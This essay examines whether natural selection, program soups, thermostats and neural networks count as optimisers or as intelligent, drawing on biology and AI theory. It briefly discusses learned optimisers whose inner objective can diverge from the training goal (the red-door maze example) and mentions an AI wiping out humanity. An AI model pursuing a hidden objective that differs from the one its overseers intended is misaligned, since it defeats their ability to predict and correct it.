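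Levin and Grafen concede that the argument assumes the effects of helping simply add up. Suppose the animals are half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4, and each gets a bonus of 0.5 when both help. Hamilton's rule gives −0.25 without the bonus, so helping should disappear. With the bonus, helping disappears if fewer than a third of the animals help but spreads if more do. It is also unclear how much of the bonus to credit to each helper. Levin and Grafen still consider inclusive fitness indispensable, because biologists can use it to make predictions from relatedness and the effects of a behaviour, often without knowing which genes are involved.

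Biologists still disagree about which measure of fitness is right. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the help and harm an individual receives from others. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that this counts some offspring twice. If one sibling helps another to raise three more young, those young would count towards both siblings' totals. Wild and West also say that Fromhage and Jennions misread Hamilton, whose definition removes only the unusual help or harm in an individual's surroundings and keeps the average level that everyone experiences. Even so, Wild and West consider it a useful approximation to say that organisms appear designed to maximise fitness.

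### When an organism counts as an agent

Biologists often say that an animal "wants" to save energy or is "trying" to attract a mate. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that such language can be justified even for a bee that has no desires, provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose. This requires its traits to have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, normally the organism's own fitness.

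This unity sometimes breaks down. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all the sperm that carry a Y. The males produce far fewer sperm, but the chromosome benefits. If a normal male has 100 offspring, about 50 inherit his X. If a male with the sperm-killing X has only 80, all 80 inherit it. A biologist who assumed that everything about the fly served its reproduction would not understand this trait. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite complete its life cycle, while the rest of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant.

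Okasha thinks that most organisms suppress internal conflict well enough for us to treat them as agents. In a review with the same title as Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting aims, and we still treat them as agents. If a little conflict is acceptable, the unity condition doesn't tell us exactly how much is too much. But it still explains why the ant's climb misleads us in a way that its foraging doesn't.

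The language of goals also has practical uses. Gardner (2019) replied to Okasha that people solve some logical problems much more easily when they imagine agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice important effects. Gardner regards optimisation as a research method. If an animal doesn't behave in the way that would maximise its fitness in a model, the model is usually missing something important about the animal.

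Okasha is more doubtful about treating selection itself as an agent. According to Wilson's review, he thinks this often goes too far and causes confusion. The two games suggest why. In the first game, an agent that wanted animals to do well would not replace helpers with animals that all get nothing. In the second, selection would have to prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. We can make sense of each animal's interests in both games, but those interests don't combine into a goal for selection.

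### Programs that nobody scored

A genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions by simulated selection, does have an explicit objective. Jeavons discusses an example by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which random strings of 28 letters and spaces evolve into a phrase he chose, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The program compares each string with the phrase and keeps those that are closer to it. There are about 10^40 possible strings, but any of them can reach the phrase in at most 28 improvements, because Dawkins also chose a score that rises with each correct character.

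In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) removed the score, so nothing rewarded a program for what it did. They started with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including some that copied a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined randomly chosen pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the number of programs never changed.

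In about 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected this by measuring how much they could compress the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random strings. They then tested whether the self-copying programs were there from the start or came from random mutations.

| Conditions (1,000 runs each) | Runs with a takeover |
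|---|---|
| Standard, 16,000 epochs | About 40% |
| No mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings, 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Standard, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One hand-written self-copier added, 128 epochs | 22% |

The last row shows that a self-copier often takes over within 128 epochs, so the 0.3 percent suggests that few soups contained one at the start. The second row shows that mutations weren't necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most self-copiers arose because programs modified themselves and one another.

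Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a later study by an overlapping team at Google, challenged the idea that interaction is an especially good way to find self-copiers. They tested programs directly for self-copying, so they didn't have to wait for a takeover. An interacting soup went through about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Drawing programs at random took 29 million. But when they drew instructions half the time instead of about 4 percent of the time, it took only 450,000. Including one more byte value among the favoured ones, which helped a program to start copying in the right place, cut this to 94,000, about a fifty-third of what the soup needed. (Knierim and colleagues give the factor as roughly 25, which doesn't match their own counts.)

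The soup's search efficiency, K, is about 0.8, with uniform random drawing as the baseline. The best random method, which people designed using what they knew about self-copiers, has a K of about 2.5. Self-copiers seem much easier to find in the version of the language used for this comparison than in the 2024 runs, most of which had no takeover after about a billion interactions. Knierim and colleagues say that other versions gave very similar results.

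A takeover still required interaction, because if programs never meet, a self-copier has nothing to overwrite and remains a single program. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the soup from combining copied pieces into more complex ones. Self-copiers still appeared, but they didn't take over.

The choice of language matters too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and found no self-copiers after billions of runs. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long. When they put one into the soup, it often took over, so self-copying was possible in SUBLEQ but very hard to discover. People chose rules that made self-copying more or less likely in these soups, though they didn't set a goal for any of them.

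In another version, which used the instructions of a real processor, the first programs to spread by copying themselves moved data two bytes at a time. Programs that could copy whole blocks of memory later replaced them. Once self-copiers exist, an observer can often predict which programs will become common by asking which make the most lasting copies. This helps little before then, because no program in the soup can reliably copy itself.

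## Whether a process needs an objective to count as intelligent

The soup of programs produced self-copiers although nobody had given it a goal, and natural selection has produced far more impressive things without one. Neither has an explicit objective, meaning a goal or score that the process itself stores and uses to choose between candidates. A chess program has one, because it scores positions and uses the scores to pick its moves. Natural selection has at most an implicit objective. Researchers disagree about whether an implicit objective is enough for optimisation, and whether such optimisation can be intelligent.

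### A goal stored inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises a neural network to recognise pictures, but the finished network does not usually optimise anything itself.

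The best reason for looking inside a program to find its objective is that its behaviour can leave the objective uncertain. Suppose a program learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. It may be looking for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in these mazes in either case. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the two objectives would lead it to different places. Someone who could read the program's objective would know beforehand where it would go.

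The definition requires both search and a stored objective, and a system can have one without the other. A thermostat stores a target temperature but only switches the heating on and off, without comparing plans. Natural selection tries an enormous number of candidates but stores no target. Strictly, then, neither is an optimiser, though Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of one. They say that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness, and that it has produced human brains, which have goals of their own. People who decide not to have children are pursuing those goals rather than inclusive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny, and biologists have struggled to find anything that selection always maximises, which supports the warning.

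This definition of an optimiser does not define intelligence. A program that goes through a list of 100 names to find the longest is an optimiser, and nobody would call it intelligent. A grandmaster who sees the right move at once may not be optimising at that moment, but we would still consider her intelligent. Making an explicit objective a condition of intelligence therefore requires a further argument. The most promising is that a system with a stored goal can compare a plan with that goal before acting, and so reject bad plans with little effort. This is a reason to expect such systems to search more efficiently, but another system could still do as well by other means.

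### An ordering that nobody wrote down

Yudkowsky allows the order of preference behind an optimisation process to be "implicit or explicit". In his view, the process's intelligence depends on how efficiently it works and over how many domains. He gives the example of finding alien machinery in space, with flexible cables that carry enormous currents without resistance at high temperatures. We could tell that something had optimised the cables without knowing what the electricity was for or finding a written goal. He also argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would be just as deadly if we called it merely mechanical and "not really intelligent".

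By these standards, natural selection does well on breadth. In the discussion of his essay, Yudkowsky grouped it with human general intelligence because both work across many domains, and contrasted them with the narrow AI programs of 2008 and with animals other than primates. But natural selection does badly on efficiency, which is why he called evolution stupid by human standards. Evolution's intelligence is then a matter of degree, and it has very little for all the resources it uses.

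Yudkowsky's earlier *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002) defines intelligence as a class of physical systems that achieve things non-accidentally by using an internal model of parts of reality. Evolution also achieves things non-accidentally, since successful reproduction looks like the goal of many very different organisms, while stars show nothing comparable. But evolution has no internal model, so under this definition it isn't intelligent at all. Genomes do hold information about ancestral environments, but organisms use it to build and run their bodies, and no process uses it to choose which mutation to try next.

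An implicit ordering also has to be consistent. If gene A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, Yudkowsky doesn't count the cycle as optimisation. One commenter objected that choices can go round in a circle for good reasons. For example, a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. But the prisoner is hungry at one time and bored at another, so a single ordering that includes his hunger explains all his choices. No single score explains the cycle in animals that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

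### Getting there despite obstacles

In 1890, the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight to a magnet, and Romeo goes straight to Juliet if nothing stands in his way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings just press against it, while Romeo soon finds a way over or round a wall. Fields and Levin (2022) open *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* with James's description of intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. They propose that skill at navigating a space of possibilities is a common feature of cognition. The space can be an ordinary landscape, a range of body shapes, or a range of patterns of gene activity.

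A similar idea in the theory of optimisation, Alex Flint's notion of an optimising system, requires even less. A commenter on *Selection vs Control*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, favoured this notion. An optimising system tends to end up in a small set of states from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A half-built house and its builders form such a system, because if vandals knock down part of the house, the builders put it up again. Billiard balls don't, because nudging one as they roll changes where they come to rest. The definition doesn't require a mind, a stored goal, or a division between a part that optimises and a part that changes.

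A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes this test too. Fields and Levin accept this, because they place simple systems that roll down a hill on the same continuum as minds. Systems that can reach a goal by first moving away from it are higher on that continuum. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin gives the example of a dog that has to walk away from something it wants in order to get round a fence. He suggests that how far a system will move away from its goal measures its patience or foresight.

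This is a demanding test for natural selection. When a population can reach a fitter form only through less fit ones, a barrier called a fitness valley, it has no tendency to find a way around and gets across only by luck. Fields and Levin say that evolution doesn't knowingly seek particular ends but "may not be completely blind either". The simulated circuits that adapted quickly to recombined goals give this view some support, at least where new goals resemble old ones.

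### Selecting and steering

Demski thinks people use the word "optimisation" for two different activities. In selection, a process can produce any candidate, test it, and go on to another, and only the final choice matters. In control, there is only one course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has one flight, which it must adjust using its sensor readings, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

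The difference affects how one should search. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients and two drugs, one of which cures 60 percent of people and the other 40 percent, but she doesn't know which is which. If she gives each drug to 50 patients, she will cure 50 on average and pick the worse drug about one time in 50. If she tries each on ten patients and gives the other 80 whichever did better, she will cure about 55 on average, but she will pick the worse drug almost one time in five. A laboratory that only wants to identify the better drug should choose the first plan, but the doctor should prefer the second because it cures more of her patients.

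We can measure a selection process by comparing its result with a random draw from the same candidates. A controller has no list of candidates, so we have to imagine what else might have happened, and people can reasonably imagine different alternatives. This is why the amoeba's search efficiency changed with the width of the dish.

Many systems both select and control. A chess program controls a single game in which every move is final, but it chooses each move by selecting among thousands of imagined ones. Demski also points out that an efficient selection process contains something like a controller. Every test takes time that the searcher can't get back, so deciding what to test next is itself a form of control. If he is right, intelligence as the earlier sections have described it lies largely in how a search is controlled, and natural selection mostly lacks this control.

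Natural selection is hard to place in this distinction. Demski considers it obviously selection, but he admits that it looks more like a process in which every step counts. Each generation has to live on whatever design it has, so a population can't go through a hundred designs that don't work, as an engineer can with prototypes. Which designs are good may also depend on what the population has already become, as with the lizards.

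### Can anything be said to have a goal?

Hanson's complaint that we can explain any behaviour by inventing preferences also applies to implicit objectives. Hubinger and colleagues show how easily we can invent an objective, even for a brick. If the objective scores 1 for whatever the brick actually does and 0 for anything else, the brick gets a perfect score in every situation.

People have suggested at least three ways to exclude such cases. A real goal should survive disturbance, as the builders' goal of a house does. Knowing the goal should help us predict cases we haven't seen. And in some systems, a small change, such as to one number in a computer's memory, makes the system pursue a different goal just as well.

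| | Recovers from disturbance | Goal helps to predict new cases | Can take on a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | From many obstacles | Hardly | No |
| Thermostat | Within the heater's power | Yes, for temperature | Any temperature on its dial |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | If someone changes its scoring |
| Natural selection | Often, but by a different design | Often | If conditions change |

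A river does better on the first test than one might expect, because when a landslide blocks it, the water rises until it flows over or around the blockage. But it can't pass a valley that is too deep to fill. The Jordan never reaches the ocean because it runs into the lowest valley on land and evaporates there. On the second test, saying that a river "wants" to reach the sea tells us less than saying that water runs downhill, which also predicts the river's route and what happens to the Jordan. Changing where a river ends up would require changing the terrain.

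A chess program passes the second test because we can predict the result from its goal even when we can't predict its moves, as Yudkowsky told Hanson about human players. With billiard balls, we have to follow every collision to know where they will stop. The thermostat is in between. We can predict the room's temperature from its goal in all sorts of weather, but we could make the same prediction from a description of its switch, which would be about as short as a description of its goal.

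Natural selection passes the second test in many cases. If a farmer sprays a new insecticide for years, we can predict that the insects will probably become resistant, although we can't say which genes will change. Such predictions fail for cycles, and for traits that help one gene at the expense of the rest of the organism. The result of the first test depends on how we describe the goal. All 12 of Lenski's bacterial populations came to grow faster in their flasks, so improvement in general was very repeatable, but restarting populations from frozen samples showed that evolving the ability to eat citrate was not very repeatable.

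The third test gives the most surprising result, which is that natural selection is easier to redirect than most chess programs. Breeders have used selection to get tiny dogs and huge ones, and Chen and Arnold used it to get an enzyme that works in a solvent. Samuel's checkers program would have learned to lose if he had reversed one sign, but he could not have redirected it to a task outside checkers. However, someone or something outside natural selection has to redirect it by changing which organisms reproduce. A person can also adopt a new goal on her own, and neither dog breeding nor the checkers program shows anything like that.

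The objection that every process has a goal doesn't hold under these tests, because the river fails two of them and the brick would fail all three. But passing them doesn't show that a process is intelligent, since a thermostat passes all three to some extent without ever having learned anything.

### Being able to make a mistake

The philosopher Fred Adams proposes a different kind of condition, that a system is cognitive only if it has representations that can be mistaken. He and Kenneth Aizawa have also argued, as *Extended mathematical cognition* explains, that these representations must not get their meaning from anybody else. A red traffic light means "stop" because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a lion has its meaning without any such agreement.

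An example in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology* suggests that mistakes matter because they can explain behaviour. A man sits at a bus stop that buses no longer serve. His behaviour looks irrational, but it makes sense once we realise that he is wrong about the timetable. If a ball gets stuck halfway down a hill, saying that it is wrong about where the bottom is doesn't help explain why it stopped.

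Simple organisms are harder to judge. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets and can live only where there is no oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, they follow the magnetic field south, which takes them down, away from the surface. If someone moves them to the northern hemisphere, the same mechanism leads them up into water that kills them. Whether the bacteria have made a mistake depends on what the magnets represent. They have if the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if the magnets represent south, since they did go south. The magnets may also represent nothing, in which case the bacteria can't be right or wrong.

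Natural selection fails this condition more clearly than the bacteria do. A species may evolve into a specialist that can't survive the next drought, but nothing in the process predicted that there would be no drought. As Adams and Aizawa apply it, the condition also excludes machines, because they hold that only biological minds happen to have representations with meaning of their own. The numbers in a chess program stand for pieces only because programmers made them do so, so a program could beat every human player without any cognition.

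Some philosophers reject the distinction between borrowed and original meaning. According to *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Andy Clark is among those who find it unclear. *Extensive enactivism* argues that basic cognition needs no representations, but concedes that anyone who drops the requirement has to offer another way to separate cognition from everything else. Chis-Ciure and Levin, whose research covers organisms that traditional accounts of cognition exclude, offer search efficiency as the criterion. Search efficiency measures how much effort a system saves, but Adams wants to know whether the system thinks about anything, and an amoeba could save a great deal of effort without having any thoughts.

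### A search that ignored the exit

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested whether a search needs an objective by evolving neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze. In the usual version, robots that finished closer to the exit were more likely to have offspring. The hard maze had a dead end near the exit, so robots that got stuck there scored well. As with Levin's dog, the route to the goal led through places further from it.

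Their alternative, called novelty search, rewarded robots for finishing where few others had finished. A robot's score was

novelty = (1/k) × Σ distance to each of the k nearest earlier or current end points

If k is 3 and the nearest end points are 2, 4 and 6 units away, the score is their average, 4. Novelty search found a way out of the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit seems a sensible objective, but it worked in only three runs, no better than choosing the parents at random, which worked in four.

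Novelty is itself an objective, as a critic could point out. The program calculates it for each robot and uses it to choose parents, so novelty search seems to be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it is an unusual objective. A corner of the maze that scores highly when the first robot gets there scores almost nothing once 20 others have followed. End points therefore have no fixed ranking, and an observer can't tell from the score alone where the search is heading. *Selection vs Control* mentions searches whose objective depends on their earlier choices but sets them aside as odd cases, though novelty search shows that they can be useful.

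The experiment therefore shows that a search can succeed without a score for progress towards the solution, but not that it can succeed without any score. Lehman and Stanley also helped the search by measuring a robot's novelty by where it finished. A closed maze has a limited number of distinguishable places, so a search that keeps reaching new ones will eventually reach the exit. When they removed part of the outer wall, so that robots could keep finding new places forever, novelty search seldom succeeded. It would be useless for finding Dawkins's phrase among 10^40 strings, because nearly all of them are new and none helps locate the phrase.

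GoodAI's researchers make a related claim about teaching, that a system can acquire general skills without one global objective for everything it learns. Their example of the child and the airport supports this, but each of her lessons still has its own test. Her parents also choose to teach her walking rather than, say, spinning on the spot, because they expect walking to be useful for many things. So a series of nearby goals can replace a single distant one if somebody has a good idea of which nearby goals are worth having. Novelty search needs less guidance than this, but it wastes more effort on places that lead to nothing useful.

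### Two verdicts on evolution

David Fogel, a researcher in evolutionary computing, agrees that intelligence requires a goal and thinks that evolution has one. In *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, he reasons that an intelligent system must make decisions, and that a decision, which allocates resources among several possibilities, is pointless without a goal. In nature, he says, the goal is survival. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. No individual frog or insect invented camouflage, poison or mimicry, so he concludes that the evolving line is the intelligent organism in these cases.

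To create the program Blondie24, David Fogel and Kumar Chellapilla had neural networks with random initial connections play checkers against one another. The networks received only their total points over a series of games, not the results of individual games, and those with low totals were removed. After 840 generations, the best network ranked in the top 500 of more than 120,000 players on a website. This is good evidence that random variation and selection can produce skilled players, but weaker evidence that evolution is intelligent, because Fogel and Chellapilla decided what earned points and nobody does that in natural evolution.

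It is also doubtful that a whole lineage has survival as a goal. An X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y can spread through a population of flies, even though males with that chromosome have only daughters. If it took over, there would soon be no males and then no flies. Selection between genes can produce this outcome, which a lineage trying to survive would avoid.

Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, also count evolution as intelligent, but for a different reason. They argue that unexamined assumptions have tied our idea of intelligence to human beings, and that a general theory should explain any entity that behaves intelligently. They have a point, since people once thought it obvious that no machine could play good chess. But a definition without human features is useful only if it still excludes some things, so a theory that counts evolution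 as intelligent should also explain why the river is not.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. He means adaptation by a single system through its own experience. In evolution, individuals mostly keep the genes they were born with, and the species changes because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Wang treats these as different forms of adaptation, so he does not call evolution intelligent.

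This distinction works well in clear cases. A rat that learns a maze has adapted through its own experience, while a moth born darker than its parents has not, even if its color hides it better on soot. The immune system is less clear. When a person catches a new virus, some of her white blood cells mutate their antibody genes at about a million times the normal rate, and the cells whose antibodies fit the virus best multiply. Her immune system is adapting through its own experience, but it is also a population of cells changing through variation and selection, so Wang could reasonably call the process either intelligence or evolution.

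### Where evidence can help

Fogel and Wang could agree on every fact about how frogs evolved and still disagree about whether the process was intelligent. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because they mean different things by "intelligent". Fogel wanted to build machines by evolving them, so he had good reason to stress what evolution and thinking have in common. Wang wants to build a single system that learns as it goes, so the difference between evolution and thinking matters more to him.

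Other disagreements look verbal but depend on facts. Whether a particular network has an explicit objective depends on its internal workings. Researchers can test for one by painting the doors blue and seeing where the network goes, or by changing the suspected representation directly, as Bush and colleagues did when they marked a location in a network's plan as one never to step on. Whether evolution is completely blind is also partly a factual question. Researchers could move populations that had lived through different series of environments to the same new one and count what share of their new mutations are helpful. If a varied history raised that share, earlier selection would be affecting which variants the population produces next.

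The claim that cells and gene networks pursue goals can be tested the same way. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025) treats a network of genes as an agent navigating a space. The researcher starts it from different states, disturbs it, and follows its path. If the network returned to the same pattern of activity only after disturbances its ancestors had often met, it might just be carrying out a stored response. If it also returned after many new disturbances, and by different routes, it would look much more like it was pursuing a goal.
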